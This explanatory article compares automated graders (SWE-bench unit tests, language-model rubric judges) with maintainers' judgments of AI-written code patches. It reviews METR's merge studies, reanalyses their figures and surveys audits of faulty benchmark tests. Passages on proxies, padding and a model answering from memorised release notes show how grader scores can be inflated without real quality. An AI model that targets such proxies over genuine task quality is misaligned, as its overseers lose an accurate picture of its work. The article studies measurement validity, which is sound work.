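# When automated graders and expert judgment disagree about AI-produced work

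## What does an automated grader check, and what does an expert judge?

An automated grader is any program that scores a piece of work without a person reading it. AI developers use automated graders to compare and train models because a program can score every new model on the same task at little cost. For code, the grader is usually a set of unit tests, which are small programs that run part of the code and check whether it gives the expected result. For research reports, medical answers and essays, it is usually a language model that scores the text against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Experts often judge the same work differently, sometimes because the grader or the expert has made a mistake and sometimes because they are assessing different things.

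An example of the second case is a small JavaScript function that the open-source library stdlib needed. It had to cut a piece out of a string without splitting characters such as the family emoji, which readers see as one symbol but computers store as several. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, gave the task to an agent running the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Research Update*, 2025). The agent wrote a patch (a proposed change to the code base) without seeing the 26 test cases that came with the human-written version. The patch passed them all, and METR's reviewers took this as strong evidence that the function worked.

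The reviewers still judged that the library could not accept the patch as it stood. It lacked adequate tests of its own, its documentation fell short of the project's standards, and it had formatting problems. The code was also longer than necessary because it repeated type checks and didn't use the library's existing function for counting characters. They estimated that repairs would take about 15 minutes. The reviewers were METR staff, not the stdlib maintainers who decide what enters the project's code, so their verdict is an estimate of what a maintainer would do.

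### How SWE-bench scores a patch

Much of the evidence on test-based grading comes from *SWE-bench* and benchmarks descended from it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests (patches submitted for review) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that had been merged into the project's code, resolved an issue (a user's bug report or feature request), and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without each fix and dropped every pull request in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

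Each task contains the code base from just before the fix, the issue text, the tests, and the golden patch, which is the human-written change that the project merged. The model receives only the code base and the issue. Its patch is then scored on two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the golden patch is applied. Pass-to-pass tests, or regression tests, pass both before and after. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) says that passing the fail-to-pass tests is meant to show that the patch solves the issue, and passing the pass-to-pass tests is meant to show that it has not broken unrelated parts of the code.

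For each patch, the evaluation script goes through these steps:

1. Reset the code base to its state before the human fix and install it in an environment prepared for that version.
2. Add the tests from the original pull request.
3. Apply the model's patch. If the patch file is malformed, the script tries to repair it, and a patch that still does not apply scores zero.
4. Run the tests and record a result for each.
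5. Mark the task as resolved if every test in both groups has passed. A missing result counts as a failure.

The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved. There is no partial credit, so a patch that fixes the issue but breaks one regression test scores zero.

One task from Requests, a library for sending web requests, has 6 fail-to-pass and 75 pass-to-pass tests. Uploading a file crashed under Python 2.7 when the caller wrote the request method as Unicode text. SWE-Llama 13B, which Jimenez and colleagues had trained, converted the text with Python's ordinary `str` function and passed all 81 tests. The golden patch used `builtin_str`, which the project keeps for handling strings consistently. Jimenez and colleagues called the model "lucky". They expected a human reviewer to dislike the inconsistency with the rest of the code and doubted the fix would hold up against later issues.

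Passing both groups of tests also shows less than it is meant to. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that a patch can pass and still introduce bugs that no test covers. The script runs only the test files that the original pull request touched, which may be a small part of the project's full suite.

Later versions of the benchmark changed the tasks but kept the scoring rule. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI and the benchmark's creators selected 500 tasks in 2024, after software developers had screened a larger sample for clear descriptions and fair tests. SWE-Bench Pro draws longer tasks from public and private projects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that a model taking SWE-Bench Pro also has to pass new tests without breaking existing functions.

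### How a language model applies a rubric

Graders cannot test a research report by running it, so they need another method. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a procedure that many benchmarks broadly follow. A language model receives the task, the work and a single criterion. It returns one of three verdicts (the work meets the criterion, the work does not meet it, or the model cannot tell) and a reason of a sentence or two. Each criterion gets a separate call, which reduces the risk that a favourable judgement on one criterion influences the verdict on another.

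Each criterion has a weight, and a fault can have a negative one. If *v* is 1 for a criterion that applies and 0 for one that does not, the score is

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ) / W₊

where W₊ is the sum of the positive weights, and anything below 0 or above 1 is cut off at that limit. Take an invented rubric for a report on a new drug: 3 points for stating the main trial result, 2 for listing the side effects, 1 for naming the trial's sponsor, and minus 2 for citing a source that does not exist. A report that gives the result and the sponsor, omits the side effects and cites an invented source scores (3 + 1 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, computes a weighted share of this kind for each task and then averages over tasks, so that a task with forty criteria counts no more than a task with ten.

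*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also tests a looser variant, in which the model receives the whole rubric in one call and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. The designer doesn't have to choose numerical weights, because the model weighs the criteria itself, but it is harder to see which criterion lowered a report's score. The paper treats a unit test as the limiting case of a rubric, with a single criterion that a program can check exactly.

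An expert may contribute to such a score earlier, by helping to write the rubric. For ResearcherBench, a benchmark of 65 questions about AI research, experienced researchers wrote the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write most of theirs from reference answers. Applying a fixed rubric still requires judgment. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two language models apply ResearcherBench's 931 criteria to the output of three research systems, the models agreed in 78.5% of cases.

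### What a maintainer looks at

A maintainer who reviews a pull request wants to know whether it works, and also whether the project should live with the code afterwards. Other people will have to read it, change it and find its faults. METR turned this into a checklist of five possible failings:

- the core function is missing or wrong
- major parts of the change have no adequate tests
- documentation is missing or below the project's standard
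- the code breaks rules on formatting or on declaring data types
- the code is verbose, brittle or hard to maintain in some other way.

The maintainers who reviewed AI-written patches for METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) could raise three objections: the patch does not do its job, it breaks other code, or its quality is too low. METR counted a patch as ready to merge only if it had none of these problems. The fail-to-pass tests bear directly on the first.

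How much the later items matter depends on the project. The two code bases in METR's 2025 study were large and mature, with hundreds of contributors and high standards for documentation and style, and METR notes that many projects have lower standards. A maintainer's rejection is also often provisional, because in ordinary review the maintainer requests changes and the author revises the patch. A benchmark usually scores only one submission.

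Maintainers normally use automated checks when they review code. Many projects run tests and style checks on every pull request, and the maintainer reads the results along with the code. The tests in SWE-bench were originally part of changes submitted for this kind of review, where they were one input to the maintainer's decision. The benchmark judges a solution by the tests alone.

### Two verdicts and two kinds of error

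Expert acceptance is a qualified person's decision that a piece of work is good enough to use, such as a maintainer's decision to merge a code change. The grader can pass or fail the work, and the expert can accept or reject it, which gives four cases.

| | Expert accepts | Expert rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader passes** | agreement | false accept |
| **Grader fails** | false reject | agreement |

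A false accept occurs when the grader passes work that the expert rejects, and a false reject occurs when it fails work that the expert would accept. Many sources call these false positives and false negatives. Using these terms assumes that the expert is right, although the expert may be wrong.

A benchmark score does not show either number. Suppose a model submits 100 patches and 60 pass the tests, for a score of 60%. The following three situations, with invented figures, all fit that score.

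| | False accepts | False rejects | Patches the expert would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation A | 5 | 5 | 60 |
| Situation B | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Situation C | 25 | 25 | 60 |

In situation B, the score is double the number of usable patches. In situation C, the score matches the expert's total, but the grader and the expert disagree on half of the patches. This is possible because the number of patches that pass equals the number the expert would accept, plus the false accepts, minus the false rejects. Comparing the two totals therefore shows only the difference between false accepts and false rejects, and large errors in opposite directions cancel out.

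To fill in the table, experts have to review individual patches, including the ones the grader failed. A study in which experts see only passing patches can measure false accepts but not false rejects. Error rates also depend on the denominator. In situation B, experts reject 30 of the 60 patches that the grader passed, which is 50%. But the grader passed 30 of the 70 patches that experts reject, which is 43%. Both figures are sometimes called the false-positive rate.

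### Construct, proxy and validity

The table shows that the grader and the expert disagree about a piece of work. Some vocabulary from educational testing helps explain why. People in that field have argued about machine scoring since the first essay-scoring engines of the 1960s.

A construct is the quality we want to measure, such as writing ability or the usefulness of a code patch. A proxy is a measurable feature that usually accompanies the construct and is measured in its place. Essay length is a proxy for writing ability because able writers tend to write more in a fixed time. Passing a set of tests is a proxy for the usefulness of a patch.

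Validity is how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. The psychologist Samuel Messick gave the idea its most influential form in his 1989 handbook chapter "Validity". He argued that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a test's scores, not to the test itself. A high SWE-bench score may be good evidence that a model can find and repair a bug, but much weaker evidence that a project's maintainers would merge the repair.

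Messick named two ways a measure can go wrong. One is construct underrepresentation, which means the measure leaves out part of the construct it is meant to capture. If the construct is readiness to merge, the stdlib patch's 26 test cases are an example, because they check what the function returns but not the documentation. An essay engine that counts grammatical errors, sentence lengths and rare words has the same defect. It would give equal marks to a sound argument and a muddled one with the same counts.

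The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where the score depends on something outside the construct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue was a request to show type information in Pylint's class diagrams. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that the human programmer chose and that does not appear in the issue. A working solution that uses any other name fails with an import error. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to screen out such tasks but missed this one. In essay scoring, the standard example is padding. If an engine rewards length, a student can gain marks by making each point twice, which adds words without showing more ability.

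Irrelevant variance can raise or lower a score, and Messick distinguished irrelevant easiness from irrelevant difficulty. The Pylint test adds difficulty and produces false rejects. Padding makes a high mark easier to get and can produce false accepts. Memory is another source of easiness. On one Django task, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2's reasoning drew on the project's release notes for a parameter, `edit_only`, that the hidden tests require but the issue does not explicitly ask for. A patch written from memory may be good, and a maintainer might well merge it, but its score is a misleading measure of the model's skill. Comparing verdicts on single patches will not reveal this error.

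Under SWE-bench's scoring rule, fixing one of the two problems can make the other worse. A patch must pass every test, so an extra test can turn a pass into a fail but never a fail into a pass. Adding tests to cover more of what the benchmark is meant to measure can therefore reduce false accepts but not false rejects, and each new test may reject a sound patch for lacking an arbitrary name or message. With a weighted rubric, a new criterion can raise or lower a score, so leaving one out can cause errors of either kind.

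## How often do maintainers reject code that passes the tests?

In METR's 2026 study, maintainers of three Python projects rejected more than half of the AI-written patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. They also rejected about a third of the human-written patches they reviewed, all of which their projects had already merged. After adjusting for that strictness, METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing AI patches. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. No one appears to have repeated the study with 2026 models, so the current gap between test results and maintainers' decisions is uncertain.

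### The 2025 pilot

METR took up the question because two of its own results seemed to conflict. In a trial that ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools. Yet on METR's benchmarks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about half the time at tasks that take people an hour. One possible explanation was that automated grading gave the model credit for code that a developer would still have to repair. (METR later tried to update the slowdown figure. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, judged the new data unreliable, mainly because more developers declined to take part in a study that would make them do some work without AI.)

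The pilot used 18 issues from the same trial, 15 from stdlib and 3 from Hypothesis, a Python testing library. Each had taken maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all the tests from the human-written version 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches, each for a different task, leaving out runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub. None was mergeable as submitted.

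Four of the 15 had passed the tests. The table shows how many patches had each of the five failings on METR's checklist.

| Failing | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Inadequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
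| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Every patch had at least three of these failings. Leaving aside the core function, patches that passed the tests had them about as often as patches that failed. However, only four patches passed, so each one changes that group's rate by 25 percentage points.

The reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a patch mergeable, and 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The original human versions had taken 1.3 hours on average, so a passing patch still left about a third of the work. METR describes these estimates as very rough. Its staff made them by comparing each patch with the human version, without asking the people who had written the human version.

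Four passing patches are too few to establish a rejection rate. The reviewers also did not maintain the projects, and they knew that an AI had written the code. METR's second study used actual maintainers, many more patches and blind review.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool. METR paid them hourly, plus a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. The three projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the models' pass rates on those 95 were close to their rates on the full set. The tasks were much smaller than the pilot's, with human-written fixes that changed about 17 lines on average instead of more than 500.

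The patches came from earlier runs by the research group Epoch AI with five models: an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of them, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. Some accounts, such as AttractivePenguin's *SWE-bench Scores Are Lying to You*, wrongly state that all 296 had passed. The 31 failures are the study's only direct evidence on false rejects.

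The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood before each fix. METR did not tell them which patches came from an AI, but acknowledges that they may have guessed from the style of the code or recognised a human fix that their project had merged. A maintainer could see several patches for the same issue, so METR spread these over successive rounds. It found no sign that decisions became harsher or milder in later rounds.

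METR asked maintainers to review the patches as they would in real life, with two exceptions. It told them to ignore missing tests, because the agents had not been instructed to write proper ones. This favoured the AI patches, since all four passing patches in the pilot lacked adequate tests. The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, the automated checks that normally run on every pull request, because METR could not keep these running on such old code. Instead, METR told them that the patches had passed a test-based grader.

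### Allowing for strict reviewers

A maintainer may reject a patch that a colleague would merge. To measure how often this happens, METR mixed 47 golden patches in with the AI-written ones. The maintainers accepted 32 of the golden patches (about 68%). On average, they judged the golden patches to be about 90% of the way to mergeable, which suggests that many of the rejections concerned final details.

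METR therefore divided the maintainers' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that the human patches score 100%. A model whose patches the maintainers accept on 34% of tasks then scores 50%. The test scores stay the same, because the human patches all pass the tests. On average across the five models, the acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards.

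These two gaps are enough to reconstruct the approximate rates behind them. Let P be the average percentage of tasks on which a patch passed the tests, and M the average percentage on which the maintainers accepted it. Then

P − M = 34.9

P − M / 0.68 = 24.2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives M / 0.68 − M = 10.7, so M is about 22.7 and P about 57.6. The number of passing patches gives nearly the same value for P. Five models each attempted 95 tasks, and 265 of the 475 attempts passed, which is 56%. The true rate is slightly higher because METR excluded about 2% of the patches for having corrupted files.

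| Reconstructed averages (approximate) | As the maintainers decided | After dividing by 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the patch passes the tests | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| Tasks on which maintainers accept the patch | 22.7% | 33.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 34.9 | 24.2 |
| Share of passing patches accepted | 39% | 58% |

On these figures, the maintainers rejected about 61% of the passing patches. The adjustment lowers this to about 42%, which METR rounds to "roughly half". LeadDev's reported range of half to two-thirds, depending on the model, fits the unadjusted figures.

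Dividing by 0.68 gives the right answer if maintainers reject 32% of good patches at random and never accept a bad one. If they let some bad patches through, the adjustment is too generous to the models. Let g be the share of passing patches that are as good as the golden ones, and f the chance that a maintainer accepts a patch that is worse. Then

0.394 = 0.68g + f(1 − g)

With f at zero, g is 0.58. If f is 0.1, a value assumed here for illustration, g falls to 0.51.

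The comparison is also biased against the models. Most golden patches had been revised after reviewers commented on them, whereas the models submitted first drafts and received no feedback. Human first drafts would probably have scored below 68%, and METR warns that the study does not compare AI with humans under equal conditions.

Objections to final details do not explain the whole gap. METR also counted a patch as successful if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable, a bar that about 85% of golden patches clear. The models still scored about half as high as they did on the tests. The gap also appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest after adjustment. Since only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, the larger figure may reflect that person's standards as much as the project's.

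### Could maintainers accept patches that fail the tests?

All these figures assume that a patch which fails the tests would also fail the review. The general formula has a term for each group:

share accepted = (pass rate × acceptance among passes) + (fail rate × acceptance among fails)

In its main analysis, METR set the last factor to zero. With the reconstructed averages, this gives 0.576 × 0.394 + 0.424 × 0, or about 0.227.

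METR expected few false rejects for two reasons. Developers had screened SWE-bench Verified to remove tests that would fail a valid fix. The maintainers had also reviewed the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one issue, a rate of 3.7%. If that rate held for every failing patch, the last term would be 0.424 × 0.037, or about 0.016. The share accepted would rise from 22.7% to about 24.3%, and the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 22. METR's own correction also changed the results little.

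One case in 27 is weak evidence, however. A standard 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.1% to 19%. If the true rate were 19%, the adjusted gap would be about 12 points, half of what METR reported. METR also took the 31 patches from a trial run and a later check rather than selecting them at random. OpenAI, which had organised the screening, stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, partly because the screening had missed faulty tests. With a better estimate of false rejects, the gap would probably remain but could be noticeably smaller.

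### Why the maintainers rejected passing patches

Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch did not work, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. The tests do not check quality, but the fail-to-pass tests are meant to show that a patch fixes the issue, so a maintainer who found that it did not was contradicting the test result. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* notes that these functional errors made up a meaningful part of the rejections.

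The pattern changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches past both the tests and the maintainers than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests but did not work properly. With Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that satisfied both hardly rose, but the model wrote working patches of poor quality for many tasks on which the earlier model had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as the two newest Claude models, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker.

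An acceptance rate does not show all of this progress. A patch that works but has clumsy code is closer to being usable than one that fails the tests, yet both count as rejections. In practice, a developer could send the maintainer's comments back to the agent and ask for a revision, which METR's design did not allow. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. It therefore presents the gap as a reason not to treat test scores as a measure of usefulness, and does not claim that the models cannot write mergeable code.

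### How 50 minutes becomes 8

METR often expresses a model's ability as a 50% time horizon. This is how long a person would need to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. To see how much the measure depends on the grader, METR calculated it twice for each model, first counting every patch that passed the tests as a success, then counting only those that a maintainer also accepted.

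| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Horizon by tests | Horizon by merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (early version) | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

The calculation starts from SWE-bench's estimate of how long each task would take a person. The estimates come as ranges, and METR used the geometric mean of each, so a task of 15 minutes to an hour counts as 30 minutes. It then fitted a logistic curve, which has the form

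ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success on a task of t minutes. The constant a reflects the model's general level of success, and b is how steeply success falls with each doubling of task length. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the horizon is the value of t for which log₂(t) = a / b.

A stricter criterion lowers a. If a falls by d and the slope stays the same, the horizon shrinks by a factor of 2^(d/b). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's success rate at some task length drops from 60% to 35% when merging becomes the criterion. The left side of the equation then falls by about 1.02. If b is 0.4, the horizon halves about 2.6 times, to roughly one-sixth of its original length. A moderate fall in the success rate can therefore shorten the horizon greatly, especially where success declines slowly with task length.

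Sonnet 4.5's horizon shrinks by a similar factor. The exact values deserve little weight, because SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths and METR had to extrapolate beyond the data. METR also doesn't mention dividing by 0.68 for this calculation. If it didn't, part of the drop comes from the strictness that led maintainers to reject a third of the golden patches.

How much a sevenfold difference matters depends on how fast models improve. The Decoder reports that Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, argued that even a tenfold gap closes quickly when capabilities double every three to six months. A factor of seven is about 2.8 doublings, or 8 to 17 months at that pace. His argument requires the merge-based horizon to grow as fast as the test-based one. This is uncertain because the study's 95% confidence interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 to 2 months.

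### Did the merge rate rise at all?

METR also compared how fast the two scores rose over successive models, and found what it calls weak evidence that acceptance rose more slowly. The adjusted acceptance rate gained about 9.6 points a year less than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5 points, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. It also depends heavily on GPT-5. When METR kept only the models that led the field at their release, which left out GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the test score.

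A blog post, Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, made a stronger claim from the same data: merge rates had not risen at all since early 2025. It compared three descriptions of the five merge rates, using leave-one-out cross-validation. This means removing one model, fitting the description to the other four, predicting the merge rate of the missing model and repeating the procedure for each of the five. The average squared errors were

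- 0.0129 for a line that slopes gently upwards
- 0.0117 for a single step up, with constant rates before and after it
- 0.0100 for one constant rate over the whole period.

The constant rate had the lowest error. The post concluded that language models had not improved at programming for over a year.

Readers objected that GPT-5 is the only OpenAI model in the sample, so its low merge rate may reflect a difference between companies and not a change over time. They also noted that the Claude models differ in size, because Opus is larger and more expensive than Sonnet. The merge rate appears to rise when only the three Sonnet models are compared. Another objection was that a first submission either passes review or does not, so a model could remove most of its faults and still fail on the rest. Its merge rate might therefore stay flat for a while and then jump.

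With so few points, adding a slope to a constant can easily worsen the leave-one-out error, because each prediction is for a point that was left out of the fit. Some readers suspected an error in the calculation because adding a slope can never worsen the fit, but that is true only of the points used for fitting.

This problem is large enough to undermine the conclusion. Suppose five models appear at equal intervals, the true merge rate rises by b from each model to the next, and the measured rates scatter around this line with standard deviation σ. The expected leave-one-out error is then about 1.82σ² for a sloped line and 1.25σ² + 3.1b² for a constant. The constant has the lower expected error when b is below about 0.43σ, or equivalently when the total rise over the five models is less than about 1.7σ.

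The errors in the post correspond to typical misses of 10 to 11 percentage points, which would put σ at about 9. At that σ, a constant rate would usually score better than a slope even if the real rate had risen by up to 15 points over the period. The actual release dates make a slope even harder to detect, because the first model came out eight months before the second. A constant rate also scores better in the test than a step at the end of 2024, although the post describes the chart as showing such a step.

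Acceptance was well below the test score for every model and project, and results from five models are enough to support that finding. They cannot show whether acceptance was flat, rising slowly or rising as fast as the test score. Entropic Thoughts acknowledged that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for models after Sonnet 4.5, and that those models might have clearly improved on earlier ones.

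### What is known about 2026 models

Later studies each cover part of what METR measured. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that maintainers of 36 open-source projects turned their merging standards into FrontierCode's grading criteria, but a grader, rather than the maintainers, applies them. Hua's *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) found no significant rise in merge rates on live projects when developers moved to higher-scoring Claude models, though in a sample of these pull requests, they had merged 95% themselves.

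Code that passes functional tests can still break a project's other requirements. *SWE-Gate* (2026) adds tests for requirements that maintainers raise during code review, such as keeping a change compatible with existing code. Many patches that passed the functional tests failed these additional ones. However, a maintainer might waive some of those requirements or raise others that no test covers.

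Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026), in *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, compared code quality between model generations by giving 300 SWE-bench tasks to an older and a newer model from each of two families. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 108 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 133, while DeepSeek R1 solved 79 and DeepSeek V3.2 solved 133. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers examined only tasks that both models in a family had solved, 71 for Claude and 56 for DeepSeek. Using two programs that search code for security weaknesses and maintenance problems, they found no consistent improvement in the newer models' patches.

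This result is weaker than it looks. One of the programs, CodeQL, found no difference on most tasks. Such tools look for general faults and would miss much of what a maintainer may object to, such as a fix in the wrong part of the code or a comment that adds nothing. The newer models might have improved in these respects without the measurements changing.

There is also evidence that AI-written fixes are improving. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal library SwiftTerm, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he writes that over the past year AI-written fixes have gone from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right. This is one maintainer's impression, but it is based on submissions to his own project.

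*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a small experiment in which people had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The experiment measured the script's running time, so it does not show whether a maintainer would have accepted the code. It does count against the claim that models stopped improving at programming, as does *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which draws on METR's tests of publicly available models.

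### Do the tests still rank models correctly?

In METR's data, the order of the models depends on whether the criterion is passing tests or being merged, which would not happen if test scores overstated every model by the same proportion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest horizon under both criteria, and the early Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest. GPT-5 comes second by tests but ties with the early Claude 3.5 Sonnet for last by merging. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also overtakes Claude Opus 4 when merging is the criterion.

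Some of these changes may be due to chance. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 differ by a single passing patch, so the test results are hardly enough to rank them either. But differences in acceptance rates can outweigh small differences in test scores. LeadDev reported acceptance rates ranging from a third to a half. If one model passes 61 tasks and maintainers accept a third of its passing patches, it would have about 20 accepted patches. If another passes 60 and they accept half, it would have 30.

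A benchmark with 2026 models shows a similar effect. Senior SWE-Bench, from the company Snorkel, has one score for passing behavioural tests and another that also requires good code quality. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026), published in July, reports that Claude Opus 5 had a clear lead on tests alone, with 62.1%. When quality also counted, it tied with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 34.7%, and its lead over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, shrank from about 18 points to about 4. Two language models judged the quality, so maintainers might have ranked the patches differently.

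The leading models now pass nearly every task on SWE-bench Verified. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2% on 1 September 2026, a spread of four tasks out of 500. At that level, the share of patches that maintainers would accept depends almost entirely on what fraction of the passing patches they would accept. If two models both scored 97%, and maintainers accepted a third of one model's passing patches and half of the other's, the first would have about 32 accepted patches per 100 tasks and the second about 49.

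## How often are the tests themselves wrong?

Some disagreements between maintainers and tests are about whether the code works, rather than its style. Tests can fail a patch that fixes the issue or pass one that doesn't. Audits suggest that 16% to 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified have tests that could reject a correct fix. Most estimates of the share of passing patches that are wrong fall between 8% and 20%. Both problems appear to be more common in SWE-Bench Pro.

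### Correct code that fails

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. It had run its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and picked the tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They concluded that 59.4% of the tasks had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person. The percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks:

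- 49 tasks (35.5%) had overly strict tests, which demand one particular implementation
- 26 tasks (18.8%) were underspecified, because their tests check for functions that the description leaves out
- 7 tasks (5.1%) had other faults.

The Pylint task, whose tests import a function that the issue never names, belongs to the first group.

One underspecified task comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for values of x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a given number a when divided by p. The original pull request fixed three issues with this function, and its tests cover all three. The task description covers only one, which is that the function misses the solution x = 0 when p divides a. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

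The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full benchmark. Nobody audited the other 362 tasks, so the true share could be higher, though any faults in those tasks did not stop o3 from passing them regularly.

### Why METR found so few false rejects

METR's maintainers, by contrast, found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only 1 issue in 27. The two results are compatible, mainly because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing. Unfair tests are one cause of repeated failure, so they make up a much larger share of OpenAI's sample than of the benchmark as a whole.

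OpenAI's engineers also assessed whether the tests could reject a correct patch, while METR's maintainers assessed whether the tests had actually rejected one. A model can write faulty code for a task with an unfair test, and its patch then deserves to fail. Chance may also have contributed, but it is a weak explanation by itself. If the tests had rejected valid patches on 16% of such issues, a random sample of 27 would contain one case or none only about 5% of the time.

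The share of failures caused by unfair tests also depends on how good the models are. A weak model fails mostly because its code is wrong. As models improve, those failures become rarer, but the ones caused by unfair tests remain. The models in METR's study passed about 58% of tasks, and later agents pass many more.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) studied stronger agents and the whole benchmark. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the description and tests for each task and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models answered no. On tasks that earlier evidence had classified, this method flagged 89% of those with unfair tests and 4% of those without.

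It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 23%. One concerns a Django form field that crashed when a user submitted an enormous year. The test requires the repaired field to return the text `0-0-0`, which the issue does not mention. A fix that returns the user's own input, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

If the method's error rates hold across the benchmark, the true share of tasks with unfair tests is

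(0.234 − 0.043) / (0.893 − 0.043) ≈ 0.225

so the correction barely changes the result. However, the tasks used to measure those error rates were clear cases, and the method may do worse on borderline ones.

Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests on flagged tasks. The golden patch still had to pass the new tests, and the unrepaired code still had to fail them. They regraded 2,186 failed patches from the 30 highest-scoring submissions, and 61% now passed. Some of these patches are probably wrong, because weaker tests also accept bad code. When they made the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Many of the newly passing patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

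Counting every regraded pass as correct would raise each submission's score by a median of 45 tasks, or 9 percentage points. On average, these submissions solved 31% of flagged tasks and 88% of the rest, leaving each with about 127 failures. Up to about a third of a strong agent's failures may therefore be correct solutions that the tests rejected, compared with METR's estimate of about 4%.

Similar faults affect training tasks. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of such tasks. The audit found that 1,091 of them (48%) had tests that reject a valid alternative fix. In each case, the auditors ran the tests on an actual alternative, but language models judged whether that alternative was reasonable.

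### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's February audit recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter first examined the descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Two reviews of those tasks followed:

- Agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, inspected the code and ran tests. A researcher then made the final decision and judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark).
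- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and this process identified 249 as broken (34.1%).

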